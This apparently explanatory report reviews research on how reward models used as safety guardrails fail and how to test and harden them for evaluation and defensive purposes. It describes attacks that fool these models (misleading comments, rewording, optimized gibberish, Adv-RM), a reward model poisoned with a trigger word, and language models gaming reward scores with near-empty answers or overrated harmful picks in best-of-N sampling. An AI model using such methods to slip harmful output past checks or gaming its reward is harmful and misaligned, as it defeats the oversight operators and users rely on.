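Accuracy well below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, usually means that the model is following a cue that points to the wrong answer. In the code test, each line of the correct program had a comment calling it bad, and each line of the faulty program had a comment calling it good. Eight of the 11 models then ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly. When both programs had the same negative comment, nine of the 11 stayed within about 7 points of their original accuracy. The models were therefore misled by what the comments said about quality, rather than by the presence of comments, which is a serious fault in a component meant to check the text.

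The maths result has a different cause. In RewardBench, every correct maths answer used one layout and every wrong answer another. Swapping the layouts cut one model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, so part of its original score came from recognizing the layout. Public test scores can therefore overstate a model's quality, because models can learn the quirks of a test.

Some of the losses come from damage to the text rather than from weaknesses in the reward models. The team translated sentences from English to Spanish and back five times, which turned one of their examples, a plain statement about which animals live in the sea, into near-nonsense. They set a minimum similarity for these changes and looked over the results by hand, but acknowledge that meaning may not always survive. The figures for typing errors and look-alike characters are easier to interpret, because people can still understand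 text that contains them.

Ranking accuracy also understates the problem for a guardrail. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the scores a great deal while leaving the rankings mostly intact. Such a change in score can move a harmful answer to the allowed side of the threshold.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model steadier. They had a language model paraphrase each answer in the training data, and penalized the reward model for scoring the paraphrase differently from the original:

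Loss = (r(answer) − target score)² + α × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

The first term teaches the model to match human ratings, and the second keeps the two scores together. A larger α puts more weight on consistency, and the team mostly used 10. The results, averaged over the alterations that apply to each part of RewardBench, were:

| Part of the test | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, altered text | Paraphrase training, original text | Paraphrase training, altered text |
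|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard (subtle differences) | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy from altering the text roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original text, and the rest came from a 3.6-point rise on the altered text. An assessor should therefore ask for both accuracies, not just the drop between them.

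The safety results matter most for a guardrail, and the method made the model less accurate on safety examples, both original and altered. Wu and colleagues think this is because their training data, HelpSteer2, a set of ratings of open-ended conversations, contained no examples specifically about safety. A builder could repeat the training with harmful and harmless examples, but these results don't show that it would work.

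More encouragingly, the benefit extended to changes the model had never trained on. Copying the better answer into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%. With α at 10, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 65.8%, and with α at 20, from 80.2% to 72.0%. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples without the consistency penalty helped less.

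The steadier reward model also chose somewhat better answers. When it and the ordinary model each picked from 64 candidates, language-model judges preferred its choices more often, up to 59% of the time. Such judges tend to favour long answers, however, and in small samples where the two answers were almost the same length, its win rate was 52% to 58% with one judge and 47% to 54% with another, so the advantage may be slight.

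### Finding and repairing unstable judgements

The next study lies between unusual and adversarial testing, because its paraphrases came from a program that kept rewording answers until the reward model changed its ranking. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tried this on 2,312 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public comparisons. It also tried adding a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one, without changing the rest of either. The reversal rates are shares of the pairs that each model had ranked correctly at first:

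| Reward model | Correct at first | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 4B) | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

In only about 37% of all pairs, the larger Skywork model ranked the answers correctly at first and continued to do so throughout the search for a rewording. GPT-4o did the rewriting and was instructed to preserve the meaning, but a few of the reversals may reflect real changes in what the answers said.

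The study concludes from Beaver-7B's results that safety training doesn't remove the instability. Those results are weak evidence for that, because the version tested appears to be the project's reward model, which Dai and colleagues designed to score helpfulness, rather than the cost model they trained to score harm. That would also explain why it started close to chance.

The fourth model's makers deliberately corrupted 10% of its training data so that a trigger word in the prompt would reverse its preferences, and the word did so in 92.5% of cases. Someone who downloads a reward model of unknown origin could get one like this, and ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the flaw unless they happened to include the trigger.

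The researchers used sparse autoencoders on the reward models to detect the reversals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, here 16,384, most of which are zero for any given text. Each number tends to correspond to one recognizable feature, while the original activity mixes many features together. The researchers trained a small classifier on the difference between two answers' lists to identify whether the pair was an original or an altered one that had caused a reversal.

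On reworded harmlessness pairs, this classifier was right 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 51% to 56% for one that used the raw activity. But the first classifier may have partly learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. When Claude did the rewording, its accuracy for the larger Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. Rewording the added remarks reduced it from 93.9% to 83.1%. The classifier also needs two answers to compare, and a guardrail often has only one.

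The study tried two repairs that don't retrain the reward model. The first turns down the 200 features that altered text activates most abnormally. The second learns a correction from the whole list of features and adds it to the score, so it could work on a single answer. For the larger Skywork model, the learned correction restored the right ranking in 81.3% of the pairs reversed by added remarks, but 20.5% of those reversed by rewording. Turning down features restored 29.5% of the reworded pairs. This method worked best against the planted trigger word, where it restored 95.1% of the reversed pairs in the poisoned model.

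The correction for rewording also made the larger Skywork model misrank 6.2% of the original pairs it had ranked correctly. Leaving aside pairs the model already got wrong, the correction would do more good than harm only if at least 23% of inputs were rewordings that fool the model. Few services would see a share close to that, so an operator would want to apply the correction only to suspicious inputs. The correction for added remarks does much less harm relative to its benefit, and it still restored the correct ranking in 68.7% of reversed pairs when the wording was new.

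### What a leaderboard rank predicts

Buyers often choose a reward model from a public ranking. One such ranking, RewardBench, became less useful as scores approached the maximum. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished messages from real chatbot users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. In five of the areas, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

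Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. Part of this drop may come from the format. If the comparisons were independent, a model that scores the correct answer above any single wrong answer 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time.

Malik and colleagues report that scores on their test correlate strongly with how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling. The scores are a weaker guide for training a language model, because a reward model built from a different family of models than the one being trained can give much worse results even if it scores well. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

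A guardrail depends on different properties, and overall rank is a weaker guide to them. The overall score averages six areas, most of which have little to do with harm. In the published table of leading models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has the best safety score, 96.9%, but ranks fifteenth overall. When Wu and colleagues replaced one letter in 30% of the words, the same model's ranking accuracy fell from 83% to 64%, the largest drop among the 11 models tested.

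The overall leader, at 84.1%, is the larger of the two Skywork-V2 models in the instability study. It scored 96.7% on RewardBench 2's safety questions but ranked only 61.9% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs correctly, and rewording reversed 41% of those correct rankings. Disagreement among Anthropic's annotators probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, the same model scored very differently on two tests of "safety", so an assessor should check what each test contains.

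Malik and colleagues describe each safety item in RewardBench 2 as having one answer that correctly declines the request and three that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect safety score, so the score gives no evidence about false rejects. Like any ranking score, it also can't show whether one threshold works across prompts.

### The same answer in 23 languages

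Tests in other languages show how much a ranking score can leave out. M-RewardBench is a translated version of RewardBench that covers 23 languages. *mR3* (2025) also used MM-Eval, which covers 18 languages in its main part and 122 in an additional one. Newer models do well on such tests. For example, *CroCo* (2026) found that a recent Skywork reward model picked the right answer across languages more often than the models first tested on M-RewardBench.

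Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, including English. They set one threshold for all languages at the median score and counted how many answers in each language scored above it. Ranking accuracy was mostly above 90%, but the share of answers above the threshold differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Even among results with more than 95% ranking accuracy, the difference reached 34 points.

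One of the reward models ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a loaded question about free speech, it preferred the right answer in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

The languages with the least text on the web tended to get the highest scores, and English got the lowest. The correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average reward score was −0.81 (−1 is a perfect inverse ranking). Zhou and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to text they were less certain about, but this explained only part of the effect. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes score differences between pairs of languages and corrects for them during training.

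By contrast, LeVine and colleagues' English-trained model ranked translated answers less accurately, so a ranking test would have revealed the problem. The newer multilingual models still rank well, so only a test with a fixed threshold reveals the shift.

The 43-point gap is in the share of all answers the models accepted, not the share of harmful ones. A median threshold also produces unusually large gaps, because many scores lie close to it. Suppose scores in two languages follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. A threshold halfway between the averages would accept 31% of answers in one language and 69% in the other. A stricter threshold might accept 0.6% and 6.7%. The gap would shrink to 6 points, but the ratio would grow to about eleven to one. A guardrail that passes few harmful answers in English could therefore pass many times that share in another language.

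The test translations may vary in quality. Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated by people, while *mR3* describes it as translated by Google Translate and filtered by people. If machine translation made some faults in bad answers harder to detect, that might also raise their scores. It would explain the good answers' scores less naturally, since translation could damage those answers too.

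Setting a separate threshold for each language should help for honest users, but the system must first identify the language. Zhou and colleagues tested this with prompts that mixed two languages. The language detector labelled 44% of them as English, and the share accepted rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

### A minimum test set

An assessor can reasonably ask a vendor for results under six conditions, all with the threshold the live system will use:

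| Condition | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Recent traffic, unaltered | Gives the error rates against which to compare the others |
| Typing errors and look-alike characters | People can read them, but they cost some models 19 to 39 points |
| Paraphrases from at least two rewriting models | Results for one rewriter's style may not carry over to another's |
| Answers with remarks about their own safety or quality | Several reward models believed such remarks |
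| Every language the service accepts, and text that mixes them | One threshold can be much more lenient in some languages |
| Each prompt and answer format in use | Models can learn a layout instead of the content |

For each condition, the vendor should report false accepts, false rejects, how many decisions flipped after the change, and how far the scores moved. If the operator uses the model's confidence to decide which cases to review, the vendor should also report calibration under each condition. Where possible, the vendor should report results for changes to prompts separately from results for changes to answers.

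A set of 300 harmful and 300 harmless items is a workable minimum because, by the 3/p rule, zero misses on the harmful items rules out a miss rate above 1%. Testers can reuse the 600 items under the other conditions, with a reviewer checking perhaps 50 altered items per condition to confirm that the labels are still correct. Items in other languages need fluent reviewers, who will probably be the main expense. The vendor shouldn't have trained the model on any of the items. If it trained the model on paraphrases, the results for other kinds of change are better evidence of general robustness.

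To estimate the overall miss rate, the operator weights the miss rate for each condition by that condition's share of harmful traffic. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are ordinary and the model misses 1% of them; 8% contain typing errors and it misses 3% of them; and 2% are in a poorly covered language and it misses 20% of them. The overall miss rate is about 1.5%. This average applies only to normal use, so the operator should also reduce the 20% miss rate before an attacker finds it.

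## Testing with inputs built to fool the reward model, and retraining on them

A reward model's average error rate is a poor measure of how well it resists attack, because an attacker needs only one bad answer that scores highly. An attacker who can see the scores can check whether each change to an answer raised its score. This kind of search can find text that random sampling would almost never produce.

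Tests on random text can miss a reward model's vulnerability to optimized gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 gave average scores of −3.4 to random text, 17.5 to reference answers by GPT-5, and 33.6 and 43.8 to two kinds of optimized gibberish.

### What counts as a successful attack

In symbols, Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if it produces answers A and B to the same prompt such that

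r(A) > r(B) but g(A) < g(B)

Here r is the tested model's score and g is the trusted "gold" judgement.

Two answers of nearly equal quality can meet this condition by chance. The team therefore added a stricter rule for a simulated test in which a larger reward model supplied the gold judgement. The attacking answer had to score above the average ordinary answer on the tested model, and nearly two standard deviations below that average on the gold model. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on 19% of the test prompts under the original condition and on none under the stricter rule.

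Counting ranking reversals is appropriate when a system reranks answers, because a reversal makes it pick the worse answer. For a guardrail with a threshold, the count can mislead. Consider a guardrail that allows answers scoring above 2. If an attack raises a harmful answer from −1 to 3 and the harmless answer scores 5, the ranking is still correct, but the guardrail allows the harmful answer. If the attack raises it from 0 to 1.5 and the harmless answer scores 1, the ranking is wrong, but the guardrail blocks both. An assessor should measure the share of harmful answers that an attack pushes above the threshold in use. Published studies of reward models mostly count reversals instead.

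### Attacks on three large reward models

The attack that Bukharin's team developed at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech is called Adv-RM. It trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly, and treats a very low score from a second reward model as a sign that an answer is bad. The team used it on three reward models that were among the best on the original RewardBench. Four people, who didn't know which attack had produced which answer, judged about 50 pairs for each attack. Two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged answers to 128 prompts. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

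| Reward model | Synonym swaps, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper claims success rates above 80%, which is about right for the human judgements. With only 50 pairs, the true figure for the largest model could be between 68% and 90%.

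Synonym swaps succeed much less often because they only slightly change an ordinary answer, which Bukharin and colleagues say rarely makes the tested model and the gold judgement disagree. A vendor could report that more than 80% of such attacks failed and still know very little about how well the model would withstand answers that an attacker writes from scratch.

The three reward models had different weaknesses. One overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another gave high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, and they transferred weakly at best to or from the Skywork model. Testers therefore need to attack the exact model the operator will deploy, because results for a similar model may not apply.

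### Who can act as the judge

For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the success rate was 83% when people judged the answers and 24% when Llama 405B did. Part of the gap may be because the team counted a language model's preference only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. But Bukharin and colleagues also warn that the same answers may fool both a language-model judge and the reward model, so that an automated test makes the reward model look safer than it is.

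Automated judges can also label harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four language models and collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had labeled harmful. Human raters found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The paper then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than random guessing.

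That result is less bad than it sounds, because the collection held only answers that one judge had already flagged and left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But reported success rates are based on flagged answers, so mistakes on them matter a great deal, especially for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts at each request, the maximum in this study, will have about ten false successes for each request where every attempt actually failed.

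*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. This removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones that the judge missed. Testers can estimate both by having people read a sample of the flagged answers and a sample of the rest. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 attempts. People read 100 of the flagged answers and confirm 50, then read 100 of the other 700 and find 5 that are harmful. The estimated number of real successes is 150 + 35 = 185, a success rate of 18.5%, compared with the judge's 30%.

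Human raters need a written rule too. In this study, they rated whether an answer complied with a harmful request, regardless of whether its instructions would work. An operator who worries only about usable instructions would get a lower attack success rate from the same answers.

### Retraining on the answers an attack finds

In adversarial training, developers find inputs that fool a model and add them, correctly labelled, to its training data. Other researchers had used this method on a filter for descriptions of injuries before Bukharin and colleagues applied it to reward models. In each round, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the answers their attack found with better-than-average ordinary answers, and marked the ordinary answers as preferred. They added these pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it. After two rounds, the attack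 no longer succeeded.

They also used the retrained reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before it began to game the score. This is better evidence of general robustness than the failed attack, because the added examples did not come from these training runs. However, the attack and the training runs are closely related, since both use reinforcement learning to raise a reward model's score.

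These results have several limits for someone building a guardrail. The team retrained reward models with 8 billion parameters, not the three large ones in the table, and used DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether the final attacks had succeeded. The team also acknowledges that Adv-RM will miss a bad answer if both of its reward models overrate it, because the method relies on disagreement between them. A reward model may therefore still have errors after Adv-RM's attacks stop succeeding.

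Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting language model worse, which the team attributes to the examples being too similar. On the original RewardBench, retraining raised overall accuracy slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, but left accuracy on safety questions almost unchanged at 85%. The examples were low-quality answers, not harmful ones, so there was little reason to expect an improvement on safety. A guardrail builder would need to search for harmful answers that score well, and label each one as harmful to help set a threshold.

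The procedure needs no human labels because it treats every answer the attack finds as worse than an ordinary one. People disagreed for about a fifth of the pairs from the two Nemotron models. At a similar rate, about 200 of every 1,000 new training pairs in a builder's own data would have a doubtful label. Reading 1,000 pairs takes only a few days, which would be worthwhile for a safety guardrail.

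The full process took 672 hours of computing time on NVIDIA A100 chips, three times as much as ordinary training. Both totals include the final training of the language model, which someone building only a guardrail doesn't need. Without it, the paper's figures imply an increase from 32 hours to 480, most of it spent on attacks.

Extreme disagreement between two reward models may be a useful reason to send an answer for review, at least until attackers learn to fool both models. Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and quality for answers from their attack. For ordinary answers the correlation was almost zero (−0.05), so disagreement works badly as a live warning of low quality in those answers.

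### Searching for errors in both directions

Adv-RM looks only for bad answers that score too high. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also search for good answers that score too low. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to steer a language model's answers, as in reward-guided decoding. It steers a model that usually gives good answers towards low scores, and a model trained on reversed preferences, which usually gives bad answers, towards high scores. When an answer's score contradicts its expected quality, they treat it as an error by the reward model.

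With REFORM, testers don't have to guess which features, such as length or tone, mislead a particular reward model. For good answers, it found errors that random changes and a list of suspected weaknesses largely missed, though those simpler methods also worked for bad answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to two public sets of safety comparisons, one from Anthropic and one called BeaverTails. They searched for misjudged versions of the answers only in the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs have a large influence on training. Each pair could produce two new ones, so the training data grew by about 10%. A competing method that mixes answers from different prompts needed eight times the original data.

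To test the retrained models, the researchers altered answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, and capitalizing or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than those trained in the ordinary way or by the competing method, though they did slightly worse with capitals. The paper charts these results but doesn't give exact figures. The test only partly covers new kinds of input, because some of the answers from the search also contained odd capitals, padding and misspellings.

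On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. These are small changes for a test set of 512 examples. But when the researchers continued training the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new examples alone, which takes less computation, accuracy fell to 51.5%, about the same as guessing. A builder who quickly patches a guardrail after an attack should recheck its accuracy on unaltered answers before releasing it.

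REFORM also corrects only how the reward model ranks answers. In one example from the paper, both original answers comply with a request for help stealing personal data. The new training pair teaches the reward model to score a misspelled version of the worse answer below the better one, but an operator would want to block all three answers. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim their models are robust to every change, and note that generating every possible failure may be intractable.

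### Whether protection carries over to other attacks

A developer who retrains a model against one attack needs to know whether it also withstands others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* for reward models and two kinds of search engine model, retrievers and rerankers. All three score texts, and they fail when a text outscores one that should have scored higher.

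For the reward model tests, the team took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 that every model under test had ranked correctly. They then edited the three rejected answers to each prompt until one outscored the chosen answer or the attack reached its limit of 512 steps. They used three kinds of edit: simple changes to characters and words, swaps selected with the help of the model's internal calculations, and swaps for words that another language model found plausible in context. In a fourth attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted a success if its score rose at all. The table gives success rates for a reward model with 3 billion parameters after different kinds of training:

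| Trained against | Simple edits | Swaps using the model's internals | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Simple edits | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Swaps using the model's internals | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% | 2.2% |
| Several methods combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

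The combined training used simple edits, internally guided swaps, inserted sentences and small disturbances to the model's internal representation of the text. It didn't include plausible word swaps, so the column for those swaps shows how the model handled an attack it hadn't been trained on. That attack's success rate fell by only about two percentage points. The attack needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49, but the increase would make little difference to an automated attacker.

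Protection did carry over between simple edits and internally guided swaps, which are similar. Training against inserted sentences also gave reward models some protection against edits, but it gave rerankers none and may have weakened them. Training on paraphrases, which had made reward models somewhat steadier on unusual inputs, gave very little protection against any of these attacks. Builders can't assume that a defence that worked on another kind of text scorer will also work on a reward model, or that a reward model that is steady on unusual inputs will resist attacks.

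Plausible word swaps succeeded 99% of the time in Tamber and colleagues' tests, while human judges found that synonym swaps succeeded 13% to 20% of the time in the Adv-RM study. The two studies used different reward models, numbers of attempts, and ways of judging success. Bukharin's team tried at most 100 variations of each answer in the Adv-RM study, while Tamber and colleagues allowed about 131,000. Tamber and colleagues also assumed that a rejected answer is still bad after any number of edits. If the answer was wrong because of one number or name, a plausible swap might correct it, and the higher score would then be deserved. The 99% is therefore probably too high, although the comparison between training methods is still useful.

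More intensive training helped further. The most intensive training against internally guided swaps cut the success rate of simple edits to 30%, of guided swaps to 42% and of plausible word swaps to 90%. Average accuracy on two ordinary tests was only slightly lower, at 62.8% compared with 63.3% after ordinary training. Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. Among three Skywork-V2 reward models, simple edits succeeded against 86% of answers for the model with 1 billion parameters, 57% for the 3-billion model and 84% for the 8-billion model.

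The more robust reward models from the combined training also produced slightly better language models. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, these language models won about 46% of the time, lost 39% to 43%, and tied the rest. Training the 3-billion-parameter reward model with all the methods took about nine hours on four NVIDIA H100 chips, which most companies that would build their own guardrail can afford.

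### What a test report should state

A report on such a test should first describe the attacker's access. An attacker may have a copy of the model, be able to see its scores, or learn only whether the guardrail blocked an answer. Process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, show why it is worth testing more than one level of access. Their solutions can be checked against an answer key. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first used a copy of each model to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The average score from the smallest model rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while the average from a model in the Qwen family fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

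The Qwen model looked safe on that test. But when the team trained a language model using only Qwen's scores, the language model learned to get high scores with very short solutions that avoided errors because they contained almost nothing. Across these experiments, trained language models reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The low accuracy is unsurprising, since the language model was small and the problems came from a difficult competition, but the scores should have stayed low too. An attack with full access to a model isn't always the hardest test, so a vendor should report results for each level of access separately.

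The report should also say which text the attacker controlled. In all these studies, the attacker could write or edit the answer. A chatbot's users can influence the answer only through their prompts, so the success rates may overstate what those users can achieve. The rates are more realistic when an attacker plants text in a web page and the guardrail scores that text, or when a system itself searches for high-scoring answers.

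The effort put into an attack can greatly change the test result. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever to resist simple edits and then attacked it. When the attack could try about 8,000 versions of each text, training cut its success rate from 72% to 9%. When it could try about 131,000, training cut the rate only from nearly 100% to 78%. A vendor who reported only the first result would appear to have solved the problem. Reports should give the number of attempts per request, the computing time, and the hours and skills of any human testers. Ideally they would show success rates at several levels of effort, so that a buyer can compare those levels with what an attacker could manage.

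The report should name the people or model that judged whether each attack succeeded, quote the rule they applied, and give the number of automated verdicts that people checked. Someone should check a sample of the failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

The report should list the attacks that the developers used in training and those they held out. Developers should hold out at least one whole type of attack, not just individual examples, because a model can learn to recognize one style of attack. Once they retrain on the attacks of that type that fooled the reward model, they need to hold out another type for the next test.

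Fixed test sets are useful because they are easy to rerun after every update. *HARVE* (2026) introduces one with 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that games the score in one of 13 ways, and reports severe failures on some of these patterns across eight reward models. But a fixed set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that attackers who optimize against the deployed system have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust on such sets. The study gave its attacker knowledge of each defence, and it identifies the one defence it couldn't test this way within its budget. Vendors should likewise report what their own tests left out.

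A useful summary could be short. For example, a vendor might report that five testers, who could see scores but had no copy of the model, used 200 hours and 2 million queries to test 300 harmful requests. It might add that they got harmful answers to 21 of these requests past the live threshold, that two reviewers confirmed each case against a written rule, and that the developers had not trained on any of the attack types involved.

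## Sampling many answers and choosing the highest-scoring one

The attacks described so far need someone to write or edit answers until one fools the reward model, but a system that samples N answers and picks the highest-scoring one can find the same errors without an attacker. The answer it picks may be the best one or the one the reward model overrates most. As N grows, so does the chance that at least one answer is badly overrated. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

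### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large model's preferences. A language model then wrote many answers to each prompt, a small reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the large reward model gave that answer its "true" score.

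As the number of sampled answers (N) increased, the small model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, because the system increasingly picked answers that only the small model rated highly. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues measured how strongly a system selects with this formula, which uses natural logarithms and gives a result in units called nats:

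K = log N − (N − 1)/N

K can be derived by ranking all the answers the language model might write from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). A single sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. Taking the best of N multiplies the probability of an answer at rank *u* by N·u^(N−1), so the top answers become N times as likely. K is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers the system returns.

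| Candidates (N) | Selection strength (K), in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 256 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

At large N, doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7 nats to K, the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen answers and the language model's original distribution. K depends only on N, so it is the same for a good reward model and a bad one. Gao and colleagues advise against using K to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which changes a language model much more for the same gain.

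They found that the change in true quality followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √K

Here α reflects how much the reward model helps at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that benefit. Quality peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice that, and so K is four times as large. For example, if quality peaked at 19 candidates (2 nats), a system that chose among about 8,100 (8 nats) would do no better than one that sent its first answer. The team fitted the curve to results for N up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000 well. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing.

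Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a judge of 70 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Because K is close to log N − 1 when N is large, an operator should raise N roughly in proportion to M. Beyond that point, extra candidates add nothing and may do harm. More data also helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range the team tested, raises √log M by about 40%. The formula fitted the results closely, though for the smallest reward models log M without the square root did about as well. It can't tell an operator which N to use, because that also depends on how well the training comparisons cover live prompts.

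Both studies measured general quality, so they don't show whether the chosen answers become more harmful.

### When a harmful answer has already passed the filter

An operator worried about harm can first filter the candidates for safety and then rank only those that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the ranking step can make the filter's mistakes much more common in the answers users see, because the reward model may give the highest score to a harmful answer that the filter wrongly accepted. Wachi and colleagues call it "safety hacking" when the system returns such an answer.

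In the simplest case, a fraction ε of the language model's answers to a prompt are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every acceptable answer. A single candidate falls outside this group with probability 1 − ε, and all N candidates fall outside it with probability (1 − ε)^N. Otherwise the system returns a harmful answer, so

chance of a harmful answer = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

If ε is 0.01, the chance is 1% with one candidate, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. The same formula applies to a user who makes N attempts to get past a guardrail, but here the system makes all the attempts in response to one request. Keeping the chance below 5% would limit the system to five candidates. A filter that made a tenth as many false accepts would allow about ten times as many candidates at the same risk.

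Both models could look excellent on ordinary tests. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers exactly right and overrates the harmful 1% by half a point. Its average error is 0.005 points, and its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 0.05. An operator couldn't tell from either figure that a harmful answer is almost certain to win at N = 500.

### Why the highest scores matter more than average error

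In practice, the scores of harmful and acceptable answers overlap, so whether the chosen answer is harmful depends on which group has more of the very high scores (the upper tail of the distribution).

Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of candidate answers are acceptable and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The true quality is 0.8 for the acceptable answers and 0.2 for the harmful ones. The reward model's scores are correct on average for both groups, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for acceptable answers and 1.0 for harmful ones.

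The share of returned answers that are harmful rises from about 2% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, because harmful answers are far more likely to score above 2. An acceptable answer needs an error of six standard deviations to score that high, while a harmful one needs only 1.8. Among 8,192 candidates, about three harmful answers score above 2, while the expected number of acceptable ones is about 0.000003.

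When the researchers gave both groups the smaller errors, the share of harmful answers fell to zero by N = 32. Extra candidates favour whichever group has the heavier upper tail. Wachi and colleagues prove that if this is the harmful group, the chance of returning a harmful answer approaches 100% as N grows, no matter how rare false accepts are.

Gao and colleagues point out that if a reward model's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to answer quality, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. The winning answer's score would still overstate its quality, but choosing from more candidates would never lower the expected quality. The fall in quality they observed means that the errors must follow some other pattern.

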